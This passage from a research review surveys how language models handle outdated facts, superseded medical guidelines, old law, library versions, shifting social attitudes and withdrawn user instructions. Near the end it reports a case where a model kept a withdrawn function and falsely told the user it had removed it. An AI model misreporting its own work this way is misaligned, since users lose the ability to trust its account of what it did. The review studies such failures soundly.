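The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from Mistral and Llama-3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart. A rule based on years and positions would be almost the same for both models, yet Mistral's probe gave the higher score on 99.2% of 128 questions. Perhaps Llama-3.1 had learned about the changes in training and its probe detected that, though memorised training questions could also explain the difference. Even if the first explanation is right, the result shows only that a probe can detect when a model has learned the newer fact, not that a model without the newer fact has any sign of the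 change.

The researchers' steering experiment also leaves it unclear what the signal represents. They steered the model along the average difference in internal states between stale and correct answers about heads of government. Removing this direction changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2, so the model doesn't seem to rely on it. Adding it made outdated names less probable, but it had a similar effect on correct names. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible officeholders rather than staleness itself.

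A stronger test of the probe would use pairs of facts about the same kind of position, with the same year in the question and similar tenures at the cutoff, where only one fact changed afterwards. If the probe couldn't distinguish them, it would be forecasting turnover. A system could still use that forecast to decide when to search the web, but a table of typical tenures might work almost as well and wouldn't require activations.

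### Looking for conflicts inside the model

When a model holds both an old and a new version of a fact, its weights contain evidence of the change. Hossain and colleagues looked for this evidence in their cases of parametric temporal conflict, in which a model prefers the older answer unless the question includes a date.

In a patching experiment, researchers ran each question with and without a date, then copied the activations at one token from the dated run into the undated one, a single layer at a time. At the best layer, this switched the model's preference from the old answer to the new one in 72 to 85% of conflicts, depending on the model. Patching had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. The best layer was late in all four models, and in Llama-3.1 it was the last. The last layer's activations feed directly into next-token prediction, so copying them largely copies the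 dated run's answer. The experiment shows by which layer the date has taken effect, but not where the model stores its preference for the older fact.

For steering, Hossain and colleagues used the average difference between the dated and undated activations, calculated separately for each kind of position. They compared it with a random direction of the same length:

| Model | New answer preferred after steering | With a random direction |
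|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 31% |

The advantage is clear for the Qwen models and small for the other two. These figures include the conflicts the researchers used to calculate the direction. On conflicts about new subjects, steering succeeded in 32 to 54% of cases and left 79 to 85% of the control answers unchanged. On every model, putting a date in front of the question worked better than steering.

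Steering is also useful only if someone knows which questions to steer. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to find conflicts from the activations of the undated question, but its AUROC on new subjects was only 0.47 to 0.66. An earlier version had scored 0.60 to 0.69 because questions about the same subject appeared in both training and testing. Conflicts are also rare, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. At the main threshold, the detector for Mistral found 16 of 71 conflicts and raised 130 false alarms. When the researchers steered only the flagged questions, they corrected just 3 to 8% of conflicts.

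The false alarms suggest that this probe relied partly on the type of position a question asked about. For Mistral, it wrongly flagged 29% of the questions about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives, the two positions where conflicts were most common, but only 6 to 13% of those about other positions. A drift probe could use the same shortcut, and the shortcut would help it more if turnover varies more between positions than the rate of conflicts does.

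### Why the two detection results differ

The probes in the two studies had different tasks, so an AUROC of up to 0.95 in one does not contradict an AUROC of at most 0.66 in the other.

| | Elbadry and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe looks for | The correct holder took over after the cutoff | The model prefers the old answer without a date and the new one with a date |
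| Models | Six instruction-trained models | Four base models |
| Question | Names a year | Has no date |
| Activations | Start of the answer, best layer | Undated question, layer where patching worked best |
| AUROC | 0.83–0.95 | 0.47–0.66 |

The year and the kind of position can help predict a drift label, because the label depends on the calendar and the model's cutoff. A conflict label depends instead on how one model ranks two names, and a slight change in wording can reverse a close ranking. Many of the conflicts recorded for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the model with the lowest AUROC, may be noise of this kind, which no probe could predict.

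Both results can therefore be right. A probe may be able to predict that an answer has probably changed since training, but not to find the cases in which the model already has the newer fact. This limitation matters less in practice, because a system can add a date to every question without first finding those cases.

### What access these methods need

Probing requires reading a model's activations, and patching and steering also require changing them. Anyone with suitable hardware can do all three on an open-weight model. If a hosted model returns only text, its developer can still use these methods, but an outside evaluator can't.

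Each model also needs its own probe, because the same direction can represent different things in different models. To train a drift probe, researchers need facts that have changed since the model's cutoff, with reliable dates. Few such facts exist when a model is new, so its developer would have to wait for more facts to change before training the probe.

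## Superseded rules in medicine, law and software

Most of the tests described so far concern facts such as who holds an office, where an old answer to a question about today is wrong. Answers based on a replaced rule are harder to grade because the rule may still apply to older cases. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events took place. Someone reviewing a treatment from 2018 needs the guideline that applied then, and a program that uses an old version of a software library needs that version's commands. An evaluator therefore has to specify a date or version in each question, and questions about laws and guidelines also have to name the country or issuing body.

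A German tenancy case from Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, shows how much the date matters. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required a tenant who objected to a landlord's notice to do so in a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025 an email is enough. In the original case the tenant emails an objection on 20 February 2025. Suppose the tenant had sent the same email a year earlier:

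| Email sent | Rule in force | Correct answer | Answer under the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2024 | Signed letter required | The objection is invalid | "Valid": a new rule applied to old events |
| 20 February 2025 | Email is enough | The objection is valid | "Invalid": a replaced rule applied to new events |

Each version of the statute gives the right answer for only one of the two dates. A model that rejects the 2025 email is giving a stale answer based on the old version, which training on newer text could correct. A model that accepts the 2024 email is applying the new version where the old one governs, and training on newer text could make that error more common.

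### Pairing old and new medical recommendations

Professional societies revise their dated guidelines every few years, so evaluators can compare one version with the next. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched a public archive of medical papers and assembled 3,411 chains of guidelines, each from one organisation on one topic. They used one language model to look for recommendations that had changed between versions and another to check each pair.

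An old and a new recommendation were paired only if both named the same disease, patient group, stage and decision. For example, a new recommendation about draining a pelvic abscess does not count as replacing an old one about "complicated diverticulitis" because the old text didn't mention abscesses, even though such an abscess can be a complication of diverticulitis. These rules, and the need for the full text of both versions, left 721 pairs.

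Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, started from the same chains but accepted more kinds of change, such as a new dose, a wider patient group or a weaker recommendation. GPT-5 extracted the changes and checked them in a separate step, leaving 1,709. Nearly a third of these (541) are additions, where the older guideline had no recommendation to replace, so they test whether a model has learned new guidance rather than whether it has stopped using old guidance.

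### Recalling the guideline of a given year

Guan and colleagues turned each of their pairs of older and newer recommendations into a multiple-choice question that describes a patient and names the organisation and year of the guideline. The options are the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible alternatives and "I don't know". When the question named the newer guideline's year, GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 70.7% of the time and the older one 15.1%. GPT-4.1 did about equally well, and the other twelve models chose the newer recommendation 45 to 60% of the time.

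Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that training data contain fewer mentions of recent guidelines than of established ones.

The researchers then changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. In one comparison GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.7% and GPT-4.1 from 78.1% to 27.4%, close to the 25% that blind guessing among the four recommendations would give. (The starting scores are seven to nine points higher than in the main test, so small differences between runs mean little.)

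Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models lose older guidance. But the scores don't show whether the models had lost the older recommendation or retained it and gave the newer one. The questions may also favour the newer recommendation, because the language model that wrote them used that recommendation as the right answer when describing the patient.

In a further test, models had to agree or disagree with the old and the new recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched at the right year in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% they followed no recognisable pattern. The percentages imply about 55 cases, of which two switched correctly. The test is strict, because one stray answer among the 54 for each case breaks a pattern, and the expected pattern requires the model to endorse the older recommendation even for years before any guideline contained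 it.

### Putting the new guideline in the prompt

Zeng and colleagues designed three conditions to separate what a model knows from what it does with a guideline:

- With *no guideline text*, the model sees only the clinical topic and must give the current recommendation.
- With the *old text only*, it also sees the earlier recommendation and its year.
- With *old and new text*, it sees the earlier recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, and must update the recommendation.

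Comparing the first two conditions would show whether an old recommendation in the prompt pulls a model towards it. However, Zeng and colleagues report scores only for the condition with both texts, so their results don't show how often the models already knew the new guidance. A language model graded each answer on whether it reflected the direction of the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change. These are three of the 14 models:

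| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Typical failures were leaving out a condition, giving the wrong strength of recommendation, or applying it to the wrong patients. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept superseded guidance and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new versions. Together, these make up at most a quarter of its incomplete answers. Telling Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence first reduced the share that kept old guidance to 4.3%, but the share that included the whole change stayed nearly the same (59.3%).

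Some of the omissions may have occurred because the prompt asked for a concise recommendation, and models were less likely to reproduce a long recommendation in full. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically wrong. Those 61 are more worrying because the prompt contained the evidence for the right answer.

Letting a model search for the guideline on its own gave mixed results. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a set of research tools called ToolUniverse, which raised its accuracy by 5.6 points on newer guidelines and 14.1 on older ones. Another system, Biomni, raised its accuracy by 5.9 points on older guidelines but lowered it by 3.2 on newer ones. In one failure the researchers examined, the model had found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents that may have conflicted with it.

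### German statutes with and without the right text

Prior and colleagues had a language model write questions about changes in six German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 it produced. Of the accepted questions, 115 concern changes made after the tested models' training ended, so a model that relies on memory will tend to apply the replaced rule. The other 197 describe earlier events to which an older version of the law applies, and 84 of these require several provisions at once. For example, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies today's law will put the liability at €1.2 million instead of €1 million.

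The researchers compared answers from memory, answers with web search, and answers with provisions from a database of dated statutes. The database system removed every version not in force on the date given in the question. Its two variants differed in how they found the relevant provision. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct legal outcome, as graded by another language model.

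| Model | Memory only | Web search | Date-filtered statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Law changed after training* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| *Older law applies, one provision* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |
| *Older law applies, several provisions* | | | |
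| ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74–79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39–45% |

The scores from memory are inflated because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. On questions about changes after training, neither model gave any fully correct reasoning from memory. With the filtered statutes, the reasoning was fully correct in about half the answers.

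The prompt may also have made the models' memory look worse in one respect. It told them to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient, but the memory condition included no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 single-provision questions about older law, perhaps because of this instruction.

Prior and colleagues tested for a bias toward new law by comparing scores on questions about events before and after 30 October 2014. Scores were significantly higher on the later events only with web search, by 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because search engines return the current version of a statute more readily than an old one. The researchers describe their evidence for a bias in the models themselves as mixed.

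### New law applied to old events

Chinese court judgments provide stronger evidence. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the old statutes to many events before that year. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes and half the Code. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims and asked which provisions applied, and in which version.

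The score is the number of provisions the model cites in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court cites. Suppose the court cited two provisions of the old Contract Law. If the model cites one of them correctly, cites the Civil Code in place of the other and adds an irrelevant third provision, it scores 1/3.

On samples of these cases, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the new Code applied and below 0.25 when the old law applied. Citing the Code where an older statute governed accounted for between 69% and 94% of their errors, weighted by the number of provisions each case required.

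The models did well on separate tests of legal knowledge. Given the text of a provision, they correctly identified which of two statutes it came from 88 to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered over 80% of 16 questions about when the new Code applies to earlier events. Huang and colleagues then added a short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively, without specifying which version to choose. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.13–0.15 to 0.47–0.50, and GPT-5.4's from 0.24 to 0.42 with high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 0.02 to 0.10–0.13.

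Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The evidence for this is good for Gemini, since a reminder can't supply article numbers that a model never learned. It is weaker for Claude, which still missed most of the old provisions even with the reminder. The reminder was also tested only on old-law cases, so some of the gain could come from models citing old law more often in all cases. Testing it on new-law cases too would show whether this happened.

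The knowledge tests were also easier than the task, because they asked models to recognise a version rather than recall it. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for Chinese statutes. With reasoning switched on, Gemini-3-Flash could tell whether a given version was in force on a given date 93% of the time. When it had to name the version in force, it was right 61% of the time, the best result of any model.

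### How often court decisions rest on changed law

Models and benchmarks draw much of their law from old court decisions, which may cite statutes that have since changed. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the statutes as they stood on 1 September 2026. Of these, 79,394 (50.7%) cited at least one section that had since been amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

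Some changes would not alter the result. For example, one amendment to the rule on dividing property after divorce replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but kept the equal shares. To measure the effect, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had cited, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. They graded the answers on the ten-point scale of the Thai bar examination.

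Reading the current text lowered the models' scores by 0.25 points on average where the law had been amended. Scores fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed, and did not fall where only the wording had. The largest drop, 0.79 points, was for repealed law. The current statute book contains no text for those cases, so that drop reflects missing law more than misleading new law.

These losses are small compared with the models' other difficulties. Even when given the right sections in the right version, the best of the 13 models scored 5.8 out of 10. The 50.7% therefore measures how often an evaluator needs to check the version of a law, not how often a model that reads the current text will reach the wrong verdict.

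In common-law countries, a later judgment can also replace a rule. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases and asked whether each opinion had overruled a particular case. GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 75% of 236 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 42%, mostly because Gemini answered "unknown" to the rest. Both models rejected every question in which the older case overruled the newer one, so they could follow the chronology but often missed the ruling in a long text.

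### Deprecated calls and library versions

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When a library's maintainers deprecate a function, they advise programmers to stop using it and often remove it later. For instance, SciPy dropped its histogram function and directs users to the one in NumPy. Earlier models often used deprecated functions in their code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study that found such use at a rate of 25 to 38% across eight Python libraries.

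The newest function call isn't always right, because many projects stay on an old version of a library for years. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separates *stable* functions, which did not change across those versions, from *evolving* ones, which maintainers added, removed or modified. The stable functions serve as controls.

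All the models did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones, while the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. The gap widened towards recent versions. The models ran these tests without reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch part with reasoning on three models, scores rose but the gap widened at the same rate.

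In one task, the models filled in a missing call in real code. Adding a description of the right function, with its name removed, improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library version as well produced no measurable gain. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models have little version-specific knowledge.

That task's design makes a gain hard to detect, however. Stable functions outnumber evolving ones by about five to one, and naming the version can't help with a function that never changed. The score also counts only the function's name, while versions differ most often in the parameters a function accepts. When models had to list a function's parameters from memory, typically 6 to 14% of what they produced belonged to a different version. Testing models on listing parameters, with and without the version named, would be a better comparison.

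Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries made after December 2023, gave the new information directly to 11 models, and asked them to write an example using each updated function. When models had only a short description of the change, 74.6% of their answers adopted the update at least in part, and 42.6% of those ran without error. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about a third of all answers both adopted the update and ran. With the full documentation, 66.4% of the answers that adopted the update ran, and asking models to reason or check their own code added about 11 points.

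A minority of the failures involved the old function. Among answers that failed to adopt the update, 42.1% left out the required function and 16.4% used the old version. Code that adopted the update but crashed often did so because of wrong parameters. The models were mostly small and dated from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably do better.

### Comparing the three fields

The German questions about changes after training are the clearest case of an unknown rule, because the models had no chance to learn it. In medicine and software, models do worse on recent guidelines and library versions even when these came out before the training cutoff, so an evaluator can't assume that a model has learned a rule just because it predates the cutoff.

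The best evidence that models know a rule without applying it comes from Chinese law, where models failed to apply the old rule but supplied many of the missing provisions after a reminder that didn't contain the answer. In software, naming the version had no such effect, which suggests that the models lack the knowledge, though the test could have missed a small gain. We can't tell from the medical studies whether models lack the knowledge or fail to apply it, because Guan and colleagues named a year in every question, with no undated version for comparison, and Zeng and colleagues report no scores without guideline text.

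Supplying the rule helps in all three fields, but the remaining errors differ. In medicine and software, most are omissions or misapplied details, and few come from using the old rule. In law, choosing the right version is still part of the problem. Even with date-filtered statutes, the German models applied the right version flawlessly in only 70 to 75% of answers about changes after training. Success rates aren't comparable across fields, because a model can guess a yes-or-no legal outcome correctly, while a medical answer must include every important condition to count as complete.

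## Changing social attitudes

A society's attitudes shift gradually, without the official replacement date that a statute or a medical guideline has. In 1996, 7% of Bangladeshis told survey interviewers that army rule was a good way to govern their country. By 2018 the share had risen to 39%, though most Bangladeshis still rejected army rule.

An evaluator can call a model's description of Bangladeshi opinion outdated if it fits 1996 better than 2018. Calling the model's own opinion of army rule outdated requires a further assumption, that a model ought to share the views people hold now. Evaluators therefore have to keep three questions apart:

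- Does the model describe today's attitudes correctly?
- Does it describe correctly how they changed?
- Do its own answers resemble those of an earlier period?

### Measuring the distance to a survey

Large international surveys ask new samples of people the same questions every few years, and each round is called a *wave*. To compare a model with successive waves, the evaluator asks the model to estimate what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer, then measures how far its estimates are from each wave's results.

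The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. A move from "very bad" to "fairly bad" counts for less than a move from "very bad" to "very good". For a question with *K* equally spaced answers and two sets of percentages *p* and *q*,

W(*p*, *q*) = (1/(*K* − 1)) · Σ |F*ₚ*(*j*) − F*_q*(*j*)|, summed over *j* = 1 to *K* − 1,

where F(*j*) is the share of people who chose answer *j* or any answer before it. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if everybody moves from one end of the scale to the other. Some researchers report an alignment score instead, which is 1 − W averaged over all questions.

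In the Bangladeshi survey, the running totals for the first three answers were 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9% in 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2% in 2018. The differences add up to 75.6 percentage points, and dividing by three gives a distance of 0.25. The last two rows of this table are invented model answers.

| | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad | Distance to 1996 | Distance to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
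| Survey, 1996 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 23.1 | 70.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Survey, 2018 | 13.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model A | 3 | 12 | 25 | 60 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Model A's description is outdated because it is much closer to the 1996 results than to those from 2018. Checking only the most common answer would not reveal this, since "very bad" was the most common answer in both years. Model B splits its percentages evenly, as a model with no information about Bangladesh might. It still looks up to date because opinion had become more divided by 2018. A close match with the latest wave is therefore weak evidence that a model has current information, unless it also does well on other questions, including ones where opinion became less divided or did not change.

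### Ten thousand pairs of surveys

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. The researchers paired an older and a newer survey of the same question in the same country, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models estimated the answers for each year separately and once more with no year in the prompt. For each model, the researchers dropped the quarter of cases in which its undated estimate was furthest from every survey, to avoid mistaking general ignorance for a failure to follow change.

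A pair counted as correct if each dated estimate was within 0.10 of the survey result for that year. The baseline is how often a model would have been correct by giving its undated estimate for both years. The ranges cover the six models.

| Change between the surveys | Pairs before filtering | Undated estimate used twice | Two dated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 2,607 | 64–88% | 54–80% |
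| Moderate (0.03–0.10) | 5,535 | 48–68% | 44–66% |
| Strong (0.10–0.20) | 1,828 | 16–25% | 23–37% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 390 | 0% | 10–20% |

The scoring accounts for part of the decline down the table. If two surveys are more than 0.20 apart, no single estimate can be within 0.10 of both, so a model can succeed only by changing its estimate. Comparing the columns is more informative. Naming the years improved results where attitudes had changed a lot but made them worse where attitudes had stayed the same. The improvement shows that the models have some information about the change. However, in 30 to 36% of stable pairs, they predicted a change larger than 0.03, which is about the difference that survey sampling alone would produce.

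The models also underestimated the large changes. They gave identical estimates for both years in 10 to 33% of the pairs with a very strong change. In the rest, their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but typically by only 26 to 40% of the real change. Among all pairs with at least a moderate change, both estimates were closer to the same year's survey result 80 to 87% of the time.

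Results varied by subject and region. For strong and very strong changes in ISSP questions about family, the models got the direction right in 94% of cases. For democracy and social inequality, they did so in about half, no better than chance. In the World Values Survey, the models described stable attitudes about equally well in Western countries (71% of pairs correct) and in the Middle East and North Africa (72%). For large changes, they were correct on 35% of pairs in Western countries and 16% in the Middle East and North Africa, so a test of present attitudes alone would have missed the gap.

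### Countries moving on a map

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, combined ten World Values Survey indicators to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with physical and economic security to concern with self-expression. They compared the paths of 40 countries across this map between about 1999 and 2023 with those produced by four models from 2026.

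Given only a country's name, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so these placements are fairly good. The models did worse on change. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model path covered 45 to 68% of the real distance. Six countries, including Japan and India, had reversed direction. The model's path turned back sharply at the right time and covered at least half the real distance in only four of 24 cases (four models for each of the six countries).

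Most models' estimates for most countries moved in roughly the right direction, but this is easy because nearly all the countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values. Daryani and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's estimated changes between periods. If the estimates reflected when a country changed, they should fit worse after shuffling. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash passed this test in every version of the analysis.

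Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a similar check on judgements of everyday behaviour. They asked four models how acceptable people in 26 societies would find 120 scenarios, now and twenty years ago, and compared the answers with surveys from 2000–2003 and 2023–2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of the scenarios, and the other three models for 46 to 52%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. The newer survey relied on convenience samples, mostly students, so some of the measured change may come from differences in who answered, which no model could be expected to predict.

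### Is the latest survey the closest?

Studies seem to disagree about which period models describe by default. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey from 2005 to 2022, using 75 questions common to all three, and found that the models were closest to the latest wave. Daryani and colleagues report that models lag 4.5 to 7 years behind a country's latest survey. In *ChronoCulture*, undated estimates matched the newest survey best in only 46 to 48% of cases.

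All three results are somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues compared each model with only five to eight countries, chosen because the model fitted them comparatively well in the latest wave. Some of those fits were probably due to chance and would not carry over to earlier waves, so the selection favours the latest wave.

The measured lag has the opposite bias, because no estimate can be matched to a survey after the latest one, so every misplacement counts as lag. Most of the countries have three surveys and the rest have four, so picking a survey at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest lag, at 0.97 waves, and Gemini's was 0.67. Claude's seven-year lag may therefore reflect imprecise placement as much as old information.

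In *ChronoCulture*, the newest survey was the best match for Llama-3.3-70B in 55% of cases with two surveys, compared with 50% expected by chance. With three or more surveys, it was the best match in 36% of cases, compared with 31% by chance.

The results fit together if models have a largely fixed picture of each society that is slightly closer to recent surveys than to old ones. The difference shows up in averages over many questions or countries, and Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest survey wave fitted best on average for all four models. For a single question or country, ordinary error often hides the difference.

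Naming the latest survey year brought almost no improvement in either *ChronoCulture* or the map study. Naming the older year reduced the distance in *ChronoCulture* by just 0.03 to 0.05, and only after very strong changes. Dates helped far more with Vietnam's provinces, where many models switched to the new map when the question included a date. Models can recall a province's name, but few texts state what share of a population held an opinion in a given year.

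None of these studies can test whether models know today's attitudes. The *ChronoCulture* data end in 2022, and the next wave of the World Values Survey has not come out.

### A model's own answers

The third question, about the model's own answers, remains largely untested. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing it, because their standard prompt named no country. But they told models to answer according to "how humans may respond", which is a request to describe other people.

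*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the Covid-19 pandemic and now accept. A model might report this change correctly and still advise a manager to refuse a request to work from home. To test for this, an evaluator would have to ask the model for such advice many times, in different wordings, and compare its answers with what people said before and after the pandemic.

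Such a test could mistake a difference between countries for a change over time. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' ratings were closest to the ratings the same models gave for the United States in three of four cases, and second closest in the fourth. If a model's answers differ from current opinion in Egypt, they may reflect American opinion rather than old opinion. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the answers with opinion in several countries as well as in several years.

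### Should a model follow current opinion?

Even a perfect test of a model's own answers would not show whether differing from current opinion is a fault. Liu and colleagues assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion. *ChronoCulture* and the map study do not rely on this assumption because they test only descriptions.

The best argument for following current opinion is that an outdated model can hold back social change. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) calls this value lock-in. A model trained at one moment may preserve that moment's norms and categories, making it harder for people to change them or to reclaim a term that others have used against them. Developers would have to keep updating a model unless they mean it to represent a particular community and time. Stanczak and colleagues add that norms are never settled, because people renegotiate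 them through daily contact.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, share the fear of lock-in but think that following current opinion can cause it. Majorities once accepted slavery, and present-day majorities may have moral blind spots too. A model trained on current preferences learns these blind spots and may then strengthen them among users, because conversations with models can change what people believe. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat keeping up with changing values as a minimum and want models to anticipate moral progress as well.

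Their benchmark uses nine centuries of text and, in its prediction task, gives more credit for resembling later centuries. This assumes that later values are better, so it replaces one majority with another. The Bangladeshi survey shows the difficulty with this assumption, because a model built in 1996 to anticipate later opinion there would have had to become more favourable to army rule.

The same survey gives a reason to doubt the first view. A model that always answers that army rule is "very bad" would be at a distance of 0.13 from Bangladeshi opinion in 1996 and 0.38 from opinion in 2018. By the survey measure its attitude is decades old, but few people would call that a defect. Distance from current opinion therefore can't be an error by itself, though it is a good reason to look more closely at some answers. What counts as polite, or which name a group prefers, depends largely on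 what people now accept. Advice against remote work may rest on a belief about productivity, which an evaluator can check against evidence.

Stanczak and colleagues see changing and conflicting values as a healthy sign that people are questioning their norms. They want the public to continually help decide what models should aim for, so evaluators would have no fixed set of correct answers to test against.

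### Testing without an agreed standard

Both sides of a moral dispute can accept a survey as the standard for checking descriptions of public opinion. If someone asks what Canadians thought about abortion in 2022, the distribution of views from 1999 is a wrong answer, whatever the right view of abortion may be.

An evaluator can report which period and country a model's own answers match most closely, without setting a pass mark. Repeating the test on each new version would show whether the answers change and whether they change with public opinion. Developers and users could then debate a change they know has happened.

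An evaluator can also ask in the same test for the model's own view and its estimate of public opinion. A model that firmly opposes army rule should still be able to report that 39% of Bangladeshis favoured it in 2018. If a model's estimates lean towards its own position across many questions, it is misdescribing public opinion, which is an error under either standard.

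## Withdrawn instructions and outdated memories of the user

Unlike a public attitude, a user's instruction stops applying at an exact point in a conversation, and in a test the evaluator chooses that point. The model's context also includes the newer version, either in the conversation or in stored notes about the user. If the model keeps acting on the old version, it already has the information it needs, so training on newer text is unlikely to help.

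The basic test gives a model an instruction, withdraws or replaces it, and checks whether later replies still follow it. A reply can match an old rule by chance, so the evaluator also needs replies to the same request from a conversation that never contained the instruction. Suppose a user bans the word "very" and later lifts the ban. Most later replies will still lack the word, but most would have lacked it anyway. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) measured such chance matches for 18 kinds of formatting rule. With no rule in the prompt, a small Llama model avoided the forbidden word in about 95% of its replies but followed each of the other rules less than 5% of the time. They therefore left the forbidden word out of their score. They also ignored cases in which obeying the new rule means obeying the old one, as when a user lowers a limit from 80 words to 50.

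### Revocation inertia

*Dead text or binding clause?* defines revocation inertia, which it also calls behavioural relapse, by the model's output. A relapse occurs when a later output does what a withdrawn instruction required, although no instruction still in force requires it. Mentioning the old instruction doesn't count as a relapse. The model must have adopted the instruction earlier, and unrelated turns must separate the instruction from its withdrawal.

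The study's test conversations are based on 67 programming tasks. In one of them the user asks for a function that makes palindromes, then asks for five extra helper functions, which may be empty: `audit_log`, `sanitize_args`, `verify_bounds`, `helper_check` and `validate_input`. After an unrelated request for a note on running time, the user withdraws `sanitize_args`. The model then writes the program, and a script checks which functions it defines. These are some possible results:

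| The program defines | Its comments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The four remaining helpers | Nothing about `sanitize_args` | Correct |
| The four remaining helpers | "`sanitize_args` removed" | Correct, because the program only mentions it |
| All five helpers | Nothing about `sanitize_args` | Relapse |
| All five helpers | "`sanitize_args` removed" | Relapse, despite the comment |
| Three of the remaining helpers | Nothing about `sanitize_args` | No relapse, but the model dropped an instruction still in force |

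A model that defined the withdrawn function in 27 of the 67 conversations would have a relapse rate of 0.40. In one program containing a relapse with a false comment, the model defined a withdrawn function, described it in the code as "no longer needed", and told the user it had removed the function.

The relapse rate of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, rose steeply with the number of helper functions the user had asked for:

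| Helpers requested | Withdrawn at once | Withdrawn after unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.403 |

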